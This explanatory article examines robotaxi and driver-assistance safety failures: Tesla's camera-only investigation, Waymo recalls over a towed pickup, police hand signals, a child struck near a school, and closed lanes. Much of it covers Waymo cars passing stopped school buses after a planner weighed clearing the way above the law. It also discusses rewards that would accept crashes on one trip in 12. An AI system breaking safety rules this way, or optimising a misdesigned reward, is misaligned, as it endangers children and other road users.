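Tesla began work on an update to the warning software in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. Tesla has also said that a technique called "direct photon counting" eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the software update or which cars had it. The agency also believes its list may be missing crashes, because limits in Tesla's data made some hard to identify.

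The investigation was still under way in October 2026, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), and covers about 3.2 million vehicles. NHTSA (2026) says the investigation will focus on whether the system can detect when it is impaired and alert the driver in time to respond. The latest step was NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), dated July 2, in which the agency asked Tesla for everything connected with an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". The agency considers the document relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of using cameras alone. The title is suggestive, but the letter does not describe the document's contents.

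NHTSA also asked how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear weather, fog, smoke and glare. Those distances determine how fast the car can safely go. If it can detect a stopped vehicle d metres ahead, the driver takes t seconds to react and the brakes slow the car by a metres per second each second, the highest speed v from which it can stop in time satisfies

v × t + v² / (2a) = d

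With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and hard braking of 7 metres per second squared, a car travelling at about 45 mph can stop for an object detected 60 metres away. At 65 mph it would need about 104 metres. An alert one second before impact is too late to stop at either speed.

The nine crashes cannot show whether cameras alone are more dangerous than cameras with radar and lidar, since all nine cars were Teslas running FSD and had drivers who could have intervened. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its monthly mileage in each driving mode. Those figures could be used to calculate a crash rate for FSD, but a fair comparison between sensor designs would also require each system's mileage in fog, dust and glare.

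## Predicting movement and remembering what is out of view

A robotaxi that has detected everything around it still has to predict where each road user will be a few seconds later, because braking and steering take time. Some of those road users will disappear behind a truck or a row of cars. Waymo has recalled its software once for a wrong prediction about a vehicle in plain view, and once after a car stopped for a police officer, lost sight of the officer and drove on. Another Waymo hit a child who ran out between two stopped cars, and the dispute is about how fast the car should have been going before she appeared.

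### Several paths for each road user

A forecasting network typically receives the recent positions, speed, heading, size and type of everything nearby, along with the lane map and the state of the traffic lights. In Waymo's public forecasting contest, a network gets about one second of history and must forecast the next eight seconds. It outputs several possible paths for each road user and a probability for each path.

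A self-driving car needs to predict more than one path for another vehicle, because the average of two likely paths may be impossible. A van at a T-junction, for example, might be equally likely to turn left or right. A network trained to output one path as close as possible to the recordings would tend to predict the average of the two, which runs straight ahead into the wall opposite.

During training, the computer finds the candidate closest to what the road user really did, moves it closer still and raises its probability. A common penalty for the probability is

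penalty = −ln(p)

where p is the probability that the network gave to that candidate. The penalty is 0.36 if p was 0.7 and 3.0 if p was 0.05. Over many examples, this pushes the probabilities towards real frequencies, so a path that one driver in 20 takes should get about 0.05.

The planner can then allow for unlikely paths too. If there is a 5% chance that an oncoming car will turn across the robotaxi's lane, the robotaxi can slow down enough to stop if that happens. But the planner can't allow for a path that is missing from the list. If very few vehicles in the training data moved in a certain way, the network may predict six versions of the wrong movement, with probabilities that still add up to 1.

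### A pickup facing the wrong way

On December 11, 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was driving straight along the shared center turn lane, towing a pickup that faced backwards. The pickup hung at an angle and stuck out into the traffic lane to the right. An empty Waymo approached from behind in that lane and hit the pickup with its front left side. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second empty Waymo, presumably with the same software fault, hit the same pickup. Both collisions happened at low relative speed, and nobody was hurt.

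NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), which Waymo filed for 444 vehicles, explains the pickup's odd position. The pickup's rearmost axle had "a significant steer angle applied". On a pickup travelling backwards, that would be the front axle, whose wheels steer. The turned wheels kept the pickup at an angle and out of the tow truck's track. The report's field for the cause is blank, but Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes the wrong forecast to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two vehicles.

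Waymo does not say how its forecasts use orientation, but there is a likely explanation. A vehicle rolling on its own wheels goes roughly where it points, and it starts to point in a new direction before it has moved far that way. Heading is therefore an early sign of a turn or a lane change. If a vehicle moves at speed v and its body is at an angle θ to the lane, a forecast based on heading will expect it to move sideways over a time t by

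sideways movement = v × t × sin θ

At 25 mph and an angle of 10 degrees, the implied sideways movement is 3.9 metres in two seconds, more than the width of a typical lane. The pickup's actual sideways movement was about zero because the tow truck was going straight. If the software inferred from the angle that the pickup was moving left, it would have forecast a clear lane ahead of the Waymo, when the pickup was going to stay partly in that lane.

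Two other features of the scene could have made the forecast worse. The pickup faced nearly opposite to its direction of travel, which ordinary vehicles do only when reversing, usually slowly and for a few metres. The two vehicles were also joined, and a network that forecasts each vehicle separately can predict that the tow truck will go straight while the pickup veers to one side, which the coupling makes impossible.

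A much cruder forecast that ignored heading and extended the pickup's measured motion would have done better here, because it would have kept the pickup partly in the Waymo's lane. But that method would predict every ordinary lane change late, so developers can't simply stop using heading. A better remedy is to check earlier forecasts against what happened next. If the software forecast ten times a second that the pickup would move sideways within two seconds, then after five seconds about 30 forecasts would have been wrong, all in the same direction. The word "persistent" in Waymo's explanation suggests that the software did not make enough use of such evidence, though the company describes its remedy only as a new software release.

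Waymo began installing that release nine days after the collisions and finished on January 12, 2024. By then its cars had driven just over 10 million driverless miles. Waymo calls the configuration exceptionally rare. One event is a weak basis for a rate, but if its cars met one such truck every 10 million miles, they would meet about five every three months at the fleet's spring 2026 pace.

### Keeping track of what has disappeared

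The pickup was in view throughout. When a road user passes behind something, the system has to decide whether it is still there, and a missed detection may or may not be evidence that it has gone. Let d be the probability that the sensors would detect the object if it were there. Ignoring false detections, each moment without a detection changes the odds that the object exists:

new odds = old odds × (1 − d)

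Suppose the odds that a pedestrian is present are 99 to 1, and the sensors normally detect her in 90% of frames. If she is missing from three frames in a row, the odds fall to 9.9, then 0.99, then 0.099 to 1. At ten frames a second, the estimated probability that she is there drops from 99% to about 9% in 0.3 seconds. This is reasonable if the sensors have a clear view of where she was standing. If a truck is in the way, the chance of detecting her, d, is zero, and the odds should stay at 99 to 1.

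The system therefore needs a record of what it can't see. Lidar helps because a pulse that bounces off a truck shows that the area behind the truck is hidden. Software can then label each patch of road as occupied, free or unknown. Treating an unknown patch as free is dangerous even if the sensors detected nobody going behind the truck, since somebody may have been there all along.

When a person is hidden from view, the car has to predict where they are. Someone who was walking at 1.4 metres per second and has been hidden for three seconds may be about four metres farther on, or may have stopped or turned back. The longer they are hidden, the more places they could be, so the car has to keep clear of more of the road or slow down.

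Memory can also fail because a network receives too little history. The networks in the scaling study by Baniodeh and colleagues received five seconds of each scene. If a robotaxi's network had the same limit and no other memory, its input would no longer include a hand signal given six seconds ago.

### The officer behind the cross traffic

On May 8, 2026, a Waymo approached a junction where police were directing traffic by hand. An officer signalled it to stop, and it stopped at the line. Cross traffic then hid the officer. When the junction appeared clear, the car drove in and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. The Italian technology site TecnoAndroid reported these details from Waymo's recall notice 26E087 in *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*. The recall appears to cover the whole fleet (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls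 On The Same Day*).

TecnoAndroid concludes that the car had kept no memory of the gesture, and AutoSpies, a car news site, writes that it "apparently forgot". Both are interpretations of what the car did. The software may instead have kept the instruction but let it expire, treated the officer's disappearance as the end of it, or given more weight to an apparently empty junction. Each would produce the same movement but need a different fix.

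Whichever it was, the car made a second mistake by driving into a junction that was not clear. The other vehicle had been behind an obstruction, presumably out of view of the Waymo's sensors. If the car had remembered the officer, it would have stayed at the line and avoided this crash. Treating the hidden area as unknown might also have prevented the crash, and would help at junctions without an officer.

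A driver has to remember an instruction differently from a pedestrian's position. The position goes out of date as the pedestrian moves, whereas "stop" stays in force until someone withdraws it. Suppose an officer holds each line of traffic for 30 seconds on average and is equally likely to release it at any moment. If a truck blocks the view for three seconds, the chance that the officer has released the line in that time is

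1 − e^(−3/30) ≈ 10%

So the instruction is still about 90% likely to apply when the truck has passed, and if the officer releases the car during those three seconds, waiting delays it only briefly. In the nine cases out of ten where the instruction still applies, driving on takes the car into traffic that the officer has waved through. The vehicles hiding the officer were also a clue, because cross traffic was presumably moving only after the officer had stopped the Waymo's side to let it through. Most human drivers would infer this without thinking about it.

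An instruction can't last forever either, because the officer may leave while out of sight, and a car still waiting for a signal would block the road. Losing sight of the officer isn't a good enough reason to move, so the car needs a positive sign, such as a new gesture, a clear view showing that the officer has left and the traffic lights are working, or other vehicles in its own lane setting off.

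The car also has to record whom the instruction applied to and who gave it. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, asks what a robotaxi should do if the person waving it through a red light isn't a police officer. He calls driving a "social behavior" and expects companies to solve such questions one at a time, "recall by recall". That may be too pessimistic, because a general rule that instructions persist until somebody cancels them would cover officers, road workers and crossing guards. A fix limited to police at junctions would leave the others for later. It is unclear whether Waymo built the general rule or the narrower fix.

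NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) also describes Waymo cars that stopped correctly for a school bus but set off again while its red lights were still on or its stop arm was still out.

The fix for hand signals took much longer than the one for the towed pickup. Waymo began the update in mid-September, about four months after the crash, and finished on November 6, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) and the two accounts of the filing. Waymo submitted the recall on November 19, and AutoSpies attributes its late publication partly to discussions between Waymo and NHTSA about how robotaxis should handle manual traffic control. At its spring pace, the fleet would have driven about 100 million miles between the crash and the end of the update. Waymo has acknowledged one collision of this kind,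 but the rate per encounter is unknown, as it is for the chains and gates.

### The child in Santa Monica

The officer was in view before the cross traffic arrived. A harder case is a person the car has had no chance to detect.

At about 8:30 a.m. on January 23, 2026, an empty Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), draws on video from the car and a school camera. The Waymo had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school. It turned left at a stop sign and drove north at 17 mph past five vehicles queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last vehicle through the right rear door, on the side away from the Waymo. She went around the front of that vehicle and crossed quickly through the gap behind a Chevrolet Suburban,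 a large SUV.

The car braked and hit her near its front right headlight. She had come from the car's left, so she had already crossed most of its width. She fell, then walked to the kerb, and later reported minor injuries. The NTSB places the Suburban in the queue, though news reports often describe it as parked. A line of stopped cars beside a school at drop-off time is a stronger warning than a row of parked cars that a child may get out.

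Waymo says its software detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge, and that the car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. It also says that, according to its model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. A car's kinetic energy rises with the square of its speed, so an impact at 14 mph carries more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph. If Waymo's figures are right, the car's quick braking may have spared the girl a serious injury.

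### The attentive-driver model

Waymo calls its model NIEON, for a driver who is "non-impaired" and has "eyes always on" the conflict. No real driver is always like this, so in one respect the model is a more demanding standard than the average human driver.

Laboratory studies usually measure reaction time from a clear signal, such as a light turning red, but traffic seldom provides one. When a car ahead brakes gently and then harder, it is hard to say which moment the driver should have reacted to. Waymo's researchers, led by Johan Engström, therefore built a model that starts from what the driver expects, for example that the car ahead will keep moving. Evidence against that belief builds up until it is strong enough to overturn it, and the driver brakes some time later. Sudden, obvious evidence leads to a faster response than gradual evidence. The researchers fitted the model's timing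 to recordings of real drivers in crashes and near-crashes, from a large US study that put cameras in volunteers' cars.

Waymo tested the model of an attentive driver on some of the reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, using it to replace the driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake. The model avoided 62.5% of the crashes and Waymo's software avoided 75%. The model would have reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%, and the software by 93%. These results come from Waymo's own simulations of a small number of crashes, so the 12.5-point difference in crashes avoided could amount to only a few crashes.

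The Santa Monica comparison depends on a short delay. Suppose the robotaxi and the model driver both start at 17 mph and brake at 7 metres per second squared. The robotaxi would hit the girl at 6 mph after braking for 3.6 metres, and the driver would hit her at 14 mph after braking for 1.3 metres. At 17 mph, the 2.3-metre difference takes 0.3 seconds to cover. A computer could plausibly respond that much sooner than even an attentive person. But an error of 0.1 or 0.2 seconds in the model's response time would noticeably change the 14 mph figure, and recordings of ordinary crashes probably include few children running out from a queue.

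### Slowing down before anyone appears

In Waymo's comparison, the human driver starts from the robotaxi's position and, it appears, at its speed. The model therefore covers only what a driver does after the child appears. A careful driver who saw a queue of cars outside a school at 8:30 a.m. might have slowed down before then.

Waymo's own figures show how much that would have mattered. Under steady braking, every metre takes the same amount off the square of the speed:

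(speed at impact)² = (starting speed)² − 2 × braking × distance

The robotaxi braked from 17 mph to about 6 mph, which reduced the square of its speed from 289 to about 36, a drop of about 253. At 15 mph, the square of the speed is only 225, so if the girl had run out the same distance ahead of a car doing 15 mph, the same braking would have stopped it before it reached her. This holds for any starting speed up to about 15.9 mph (the square root of 253), however hard the car braked. A slower car also covers less ground during the reaction time, which leaves it more distance to brake.

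The speed limit where the car hit her was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet earlier. The Waymo's speed of 17 mph was 8 mph below the higher limit. It may well have kept to the lower one too, since going from 15 to 17 mph over that distance takes only gentle acceleration. But children getting out of cars were still a danger past the sign ending the school zone, because the queue extended beyond it.

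The model driver would have avoided hitting the girl by going a little slower than the robotaxi. Starting at 17 mph, that driver hits her at 14 mph. Starting at 12 mph, with the same hard braking and a response time of at least half a second, the driver would have stopped short of her. In this crash, starting 5 mph slower would have protected the child more than the robotaxi's faster reaction did.

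Waymo can fairly argue that many people would have driven past the school at 17 mph or faster, but nobody has published the speeds of other drivers on that street that morning, so we don't know how the car compared with typical drivers. A car also can't crawl past every vehicle that might hide a child. Driving at 12 mph instead of 17 makes a trip take about 40% longer, which few passengers or other drivers would accept across a whole city. But over 100 metres beside a school, it adds only five to six seconds. To slow down selectively, the software would have to estimate how likely a hidden child is in each place. The school, the hour and the queue all suggested a high chance, and the car had just let a passenger out there.

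Waymo's claim about the car's reaction is therefore plausible, but it doesn't fully account for whether the car was driving carefully. NHTSA opened an investigation five days after the crash. The agency said it would examine whether the car had shown appropriate caution given the nearby school, the drop-off hour and the presence of children. It would also examine how Waymo's cars are meant to behave around schools.

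The NTSB is investigating separately. Its preliminary account of March 3, 2026, gives no speed at impact and no probable cause, so the figure of under 6 mph still comes only from Waymo. In late November 2026, Claims Journal mentioned both investigations but reported no outcome for either.

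## When two driving rules conflict: stopped school buses

Children who get off a school bus often cross the road in front of it, where the bus hides them from traffic. US states therefore require drivers to wait while the bus's red lights are flashing and its stop arm, a hinged stop sign on its side, is extended. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly stopped for such buses and then drove on while the signals were still active.

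In its December 2025 recall filing with NHTSA, which covers 3,067 vehicles, Waymo attributes this to a conflict with another rule. Waymo designed its cars not to hold up "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. If the software estimated that a waiting car was impeding the school bus or another priority vehicle, the car would move off to get out of the way.

The yielding feature was old, but the fault appeared only with the software release of August 20, 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. That release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions, and as a result it sometimes estimated that a car stopped for a school bus was in someone's way.

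One of these drives prompted the federal investigation. On September 22, 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta came out of a side street towards the right side of a stopped bus, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). The car stopped, then steered right to miss the front corner of the bus, turned left across its front, and drove away along its other side. It passed children getting off, the bus's crossing arm (a rod that keeps children from walking too close to the front) and the stop arm. The car hit nothing, so its steering and obstacle detection seem to have worked, but it should have stayed where it was.

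### A planner that adds up costs

A common way to build a planner is to give each bad outcome a weight, multiply the weight by the probability of that outcome, and add up the results for each possible action:

expected cost = weight 1 × probability 1 + weight 2 × probability 2 + …

The car takes the action with the lowest total. Waymo has not said whether its planner works this way, but a small invented example reproduces the behaviour in its filing. Suppose impeding a priority vehicle has a weight of 10 and passing an active school bus has a weight of 8. The software is 95% sure that the bus ahead is active, so going costs 8 × 0.95 = 7.6. The cost of staying depends on how likely it is that the car is impeding someone:

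| Probability of impeding | Cost of staying | Cost of going | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 7.6 | The car stays |
| 0.76 | 7.6 | 7.6 | A tie |
| 0.90 | 9.0 | 7.6 | The car goes |

If the old prediction software usually gave 0.05 at a stopped bus and the new version sometimes gave 0.9, the car would start passing stopped buses even though nobody had changed the weights or the school-bus detection code.

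The weights in this example were always wrong. An engineer thinking of an ambulance might have considered a weight of 10 for impeding sensible, and no test would have shown the problem while the probability stayed low near school buses. The new prediction software could also have passed its own tests if it was better on average and worse only near stopped buses.

Repeated decisions make such a fault more likely to show. A planner that updates ten times a second makes 300 decisions during a 30-second stop, and one wrong decision is enough to start the car moving. If the estimate rose above 0.76 by chance in one update out of 1,000, independently of the others, the car would set off during 26% of such stops. Consecutive estimates are usually similar, so the real figure would be lower, and developers can reduce it further by requiring the estimate to stay high for several seconds before the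 car moves.

Raising the weight for passing an active bus above about 10.5 would keep the car still in this example, even if it were certainly impeding someone. But the software will not always put the probability that the bus is active at 95%. At 50%, the weight would have to be above 20. At a weight of 100, the car would wait behind a bus that was only 15% likely to be active, even with an ambulance certainly stuck behind the car, because the expected penalty would be 15 for going and 10 for staying. Each weight also has to make sense relative to every other. Twenty concerns form 190 pairs, few of which will ever conflict in a test.

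### Ranking the rules

Developers can rank driving rules instead of weighing them against one another. Andrea Censi, Emilio Frazzoli and colleagues at the self-driving company nuTonomy proposed this in a 2019 paper on "rulebooks". Each rule measures how badly a possible outcome violates it, and the rulebook specifies which rules take priority over others. One outcome is better than another if, for every rule it violates more badly, it violates a higher-priority rule less badly.

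A rulebook for the school bus case might rank avoiding people first, then waiting for an active bus, then keeping clear of priority vehicles, then making progress. A car following it would wait for the bus even if it were certainly blocking a priority vehicle, because going would violate a higher-ranked rule. With this ranking, the change in Waymo's prediction software would have made no difference.

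Ranking also works well in many cases where breaking a rule is right. If a child runs into the road and the car can avoid hitting her only by crossing a double line, the rule against hitting people outranks the rule against crossing the line. A company doesn't have to rank every pair of rules at the start. It can rank some pairs later, or according to a particular state's law, without reversing existing rankings.

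Ranking the rules causes problems when the better choice depends on how much each rule is violated. Suppose a car is first in the queue at a red light, and an ambulance behind it could get through if the car rolled half a metre over the stop line. If obeying signals ranks above yielding to ambulances, the car will not move. If yielding ranks higher, the car may drive through the junction on red. Engineers can write a narrower rule that ignores half a metre, but then they have to foresee each such case.

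Uncertainty causes a similar problem. Under a strict ranking that puts the school bus rule first, even a one in 1,000 chance that a parked yellow truck was an active school bus would outweigh the certainty of blocking a fire engine. Developers therefore need a cut-off, such as treating a vehicle as an active school bus if the probability is above 10%. The car would then stop at 10.1% and pass at 9.9%, so the result again depends on a number somebody chose and on how well the software reads the lights.

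The ranking has to include the law's exceptions. In Texas, a driver may proceed once the bus driver signals, and oncoming traffic need not stop if a space or a physical barrier divides the road. The exceptions differ in other states. In its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo whether its cars' approach to school buses varies by location, and if so why.

### Proving that the car will not hit anyone

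Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in 2017, takes another approach. It turns a few principles of careful driving into formulas and checks every proposed manoeuvre against them. For one vehicle following another, the smallest safe gap is

gap = v × t + ½ × a × t² + (v + a × t)² / (2b) − u² / (2B)

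where v is the speed of the car behind, u the speed of the vehicle in front, and t the response time of the car behind. The formula assumes the worst, namely that the car behind accelerates at a until it responds and then brakes only at b, while the vehicle in front brakes as hard as it can, at B. If a car and a school bus are both doing 25 mph, with a response time of 0.5 seconds and values of 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared for a, b and B, the gap has to be about 17 metres.

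RSS would therefore keep a robotaxi from running into the back of a bus that stops suddenly. But once both have stopped, this formula gives the car no reason to wait. RSS also requires caution where something blocks the view, so the car would have to pass the bus slowly. At 5 mph, with the same response time and braking, it could stop in under two metres. Depending on the gap and on how fast engineers assume a hidden child can run, RSS might allow the car to pass even though doing so is illegal.

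Waymo makes a similar argument in its recall filing. It says that passing a stopped bus may increase the risk of a collision compared with waiting, but that the sensors and software for avoiding people "remained fully functional" during these drives. That is a fair point about how likely a collision was. But besides preventing collisions that drivers can foresee, the law lets a bus driver send a child across the road on the assumption that every car will stay stopped. A car that passes, however slowly and carefully, breaks that assumption, and the child may react by running or stopping in its path.

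RSS allows a car to break ordinary traffic rules in an emergency, because one of its principles requires the car to avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another. It could also be used to check the decisions of a planner that ranks or weighs the other rules. But RSS alone cannot choose between waiting for a bus and clearing the way for one, since neither has to involve a collision.

### Learning what to value

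The rewards that developers use in training are also sets of numbers that somebody chose, and Bradley Knox, Peter Stone and colleagues, in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2023), found serious flaws in the ones that researchers had published. They proposed eight checks. One is to work out how much risk a reward would accept. If a completed trip earns 1 point, a crash costs 10 and staying parked earns nothing, then driving is worthwhile as long as

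(1 − p) × 1 − p × 10 > 0, or p < 1/11

where p is the chance of crashing. A car trained on this reward would accept a crash on one trip in 12. On five-mile trips, that is a crash every 60 miles. Among the published rewards that Knox and colleagues examined, the acceptable crash rate was often far above their estimates for drunk teenage drivers.

The same check would have exposed the flaw in the invented planner. It will pass a bus that it is 95% sure is unloading children once the chance of impeding a priority vehicle reaches 76%. Few people would approve that trade if asked, but nobody would notice it by looking at the numbers 10 and 8.

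A reward can also be incomplete. If it penalises collisions and delay but not passing a school bus with its stop arm out, the network will learn to pass carefully, because that saves time. Even a complete reward only helps if training includes enough cases where a bus has its stop arm out and another driver seems to want the car to move. Training the network to copy human drivers instead is also a problem, because many of them pass stopped buses too.

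A stop sign on a bus also looks much like one on a post, where the correct response is to stop and then go. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the autonomous-vehicle safety researcher Phil Koopman expects systems trained end to end to struggle with this kind of rare rule, though he says it may not be the cause in Waymo's case. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs transport for Austin's school district, said that Waymo's cars "treat the school bus like a stop sign", according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* in School Transportation News. A car could behave this way because its software has learned the wrong meaning of the sign or because it classifies the stopped car as blocking traffic.

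Waymo's separate on-board check against the traffic code did not prevent these drives. It may not have covered school buses, or the yielding feature may have overridden it. Waymo's filing does not mention the check.

### The November 2025 update

Waymo's engineers found the fault in October 2025 while looking into a rise in the number of cars passing school buses. On October 30, a safety committee decided to release a correction before the next regular update. Waymo installed it in stages between November 5 and November 17. According to the filing, cars with the new software no longer prioritize clearing the way for other vehicles over staying stopped for a school bus. This wording suggests that the software ranks the two rules, but Waymo could have achieved the same result by changing a weight or correcting the prediction.

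On November 20, Austin ISD's lawyers wrote to Waymo that its cars had illegally passed Austin school buses 19 times since the start of the school year (*Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066*, 2025). They said five of these came after Waymo had assured them on November 5 that updates were in place. In one, a Waymo passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

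The five cases are weak evidence that the update failed. The district's videos run from August 19 to November 14, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*, and Waymo finished installing the update on November 17, so some or all of the five cars may still have had the old software. The cases do suggest that Waymo reassured the district too early.

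The fault may not explain all of the other 14 cases. Waymo linked only 12 citations to it, all between September 25 and November 14, so at least seven of Austin's 19 violations are not on its list. Some of these may date from before mid-September, when the faulty release was not yet widespread. Hafezizadeh also said that some cars did not stop at all before passing, whereas the fault made cars stop or slow down and then set off again. An update aimed at the yielding feature would not fix such cases, although Waymo says that the update also contained "other enhancements" to behaviour around school buses.

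The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until the company could guarantee they would obey the law. In an email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it had suspended service during those hours and whether it planned a recall. Waymo announced the recall in early December but refused to suspend service. It said its cars now did better than human drivers in these situations, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*.

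Stopping for more than eight hours a day would have been costly for a taxi service. But Koopman points out that Waymo could also have put safety drivers in the cars or used the apps that track school buses to route cars around them. Either measure would have given Waymo time to test the update while protecting children from a fault it already knew about.

The recall changed nothing on the road, because all 3,067 robotaxis had received the update more than three weeks before Waymo filed the notice. The cars also kept driving, although Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026) describes the recall as removing them from service.

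### Violations after the update

In early December, Hafezizadeh offered Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers, and the company brought two cars for four hours of tests. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists three later violations in December and one on January 12, 2026. By mid-January, the district had counted 24 in total.

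There were five more violations on record in about two months, or roughly six school weeks excluding holidays, and at least four happened after every car had the update. The district had counted 1.5 violations a week in the autumn, a rate that would have produced about nine over six weeks. If the rate had not changed, there would still have been about a 12% chance of five or fewer. The update may have helped, but these numbers are too small to show it, and it clearly did not solve the problem.

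Human error also played a part in at least one of the later cases. At 7:55 a.m. on January 12, an Austin school bus was picking up students on East Oltorf Street, an undivided road with two through lanes in each direction. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent a question to remote assistance, the staff who answer queries from the cars: "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, another car drove past on its right. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo passed the bus with the stop arms still out, followed by the car behind it.

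At least on the preliminary account, this failure differed from the one in the recall. The Waymo had stopped and sent the right question. If the software treats the answer "No" as conclusive, the estimated probability that the bus is active drops almost to zero. A weighted planner then assigns almost no penalty to driving on, and a planner that strictly ranks its rules has no rule to apply.

A more careful design would combine the agent's answer with the car's own evidence. Suppose the software estimates a 95% chance that the bus is active, and agents give the wrong answer one time in 50. The odds that the bus is active start at 19 to 1, and a "No" multiplies them by 0.02/0.98, or about 1/49. That leaves a 28% chance that the bus is active. In the invented example, the expected penalty would then be 2.2 for going and, with a 5% chance of impeding anyone, 0.5 for staying, so the car would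 wait. If the software had started at 50%, the same answer would leave only a 2% chance, and the car would go. Nobody outside the investigation knows what the Waymo's software estimated before it requested help.

School Bus Fleet's headline, *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), overstates the finding. The NTSB has reported the agent's answer but has not determined a probable cause, and it is still investigating this case and the others in Austin, including one on January 14. The agent's mistake also doesn't explain why the software needed the agent's help with a bus whose lights were flashing in clear daylight. School Bus Fleet cites a local report that Waymo and the district were testing the lighting patterns of stop arms, so the cars may have had trouble reading some of them.

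NHTSA had raised the possibility of an error by a remote agent before this happened. On December 3, it asked Waymo to explain the role of remote assistance at stopped school buses and the criteria that the software or an agent used to decide whether a car could proceed.

### NHTSA's second investigation

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to investigate whether a recall had fixed the defect. The agency wrote that "a majority of incidents occurred" after the date Waymo gave for completing the remedy, as quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. NHTSA will also look for the causes of the later incidents. The public version of the document omits the total number of incidents as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026),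 a post on a little-known blog.

Whether a majority of incidents after the update is a bad sign depends on how long that period was. In a hypothetical case, cars pass 25 stopped buses in the three months before the update is complete and 35 in the twelve months after. Most of the incidents come after the update, but the monthly rate has fallen from about eight to about three. The fleet may also have grown, and people were presumably watching more closely after the publicity, so the later count could be higher for those reasons too.

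Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had "received no citations since March 2026", according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. If that is correct, it is strong evidence of improvement in Austin, where the district has cameras on all 519 of its buses. With no citations in the roughly 20 school weeks between the end of March and early November, the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of 0.15 citations a week, a tenth of the rate in autumn 2025. This assumes that the cars met as many buses as before and that the cameras caught any offences.

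The claim is weaker elsewhere. Koopman notes that reports from Atlanta depended on somebody seeing a robotaxi commit the violation, and a car that nobody films gets no citation. The earliest case that Waymo traced to the fault, from September 22, 2025, also led to no citation, and Waymo found it through its own monitoring.

Waymo's reply also makes the November update look less effective. If incidents stopped when citations did, the 35 later incidents in the invented case would all have happened in the four and a half months to the end of March. That is nearly eight a month, about the same as before the update, so the improvement would have come from some later change. If incidents continued without citations, the update may have helped more, but the problem would still be there. NHTSA can determine which happened if Waymo provides the incident dates and the number of times its cars met a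 stopped school bus, both of which the agency requested in December 2025.

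## Closed lanes, roadworks and floods

Road crews close lanes with cones, signs and parked trucks in arrangements that change from one night to the next, whereas the warning lights and stop arm on a school bus look much the same on every bus. Waymo's two freeway recalls of 2026 list 24 cases in which its cars drove into closed lanes or construction zones. In a separate case that April, a Waymo detected floodwater that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove into it anyway.

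### How a closed lane can match the map

A robotaxi plans its path using the lanes on its stored map and any unmapped objects its sensors detect. This works well for a parked van, because the van physically blocks the lane and the planner has to steer round it.

A closed lane may be empty for hundreds of metres. The road surface, barriers and painted lines are where they were when Waymo mapped them, so almost every sensor reading matches the map. Only a few cones, signs and lights show that the lane is closed, and they take up a tiny part of the scene. Andrew Hawkins, transportation editor of The Verge, suggested in KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026) that reliance on detailed maps is part of the difficulty. Maps can't be the whole problem, because the cameras of a car without one would also show an empty lane with clear markings.

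One way to combine the two is to treat the map as a starting probability and each clue as evidence for or against it:

new odds of closure = old odds × (how often the clue appears at closed lanes ÷ how often it appears at open ones)

Suppose a car finds a mapped freeway lane closed one time in 1,000, so the odds of a closure start at 1 to 999. Suppose also that a roadworks sign multiplies those odds by 30, a row of cones by 20 and a flashing arrow board by 20. These figures are invented, but none of the multipliers should be very large, since signs often stay up after the work has ended and cones may mark work on the shoulder. If the clues are independent, all three together make a closure 92% likely, while the cones and arrow board without the sign make it only 29% likely.

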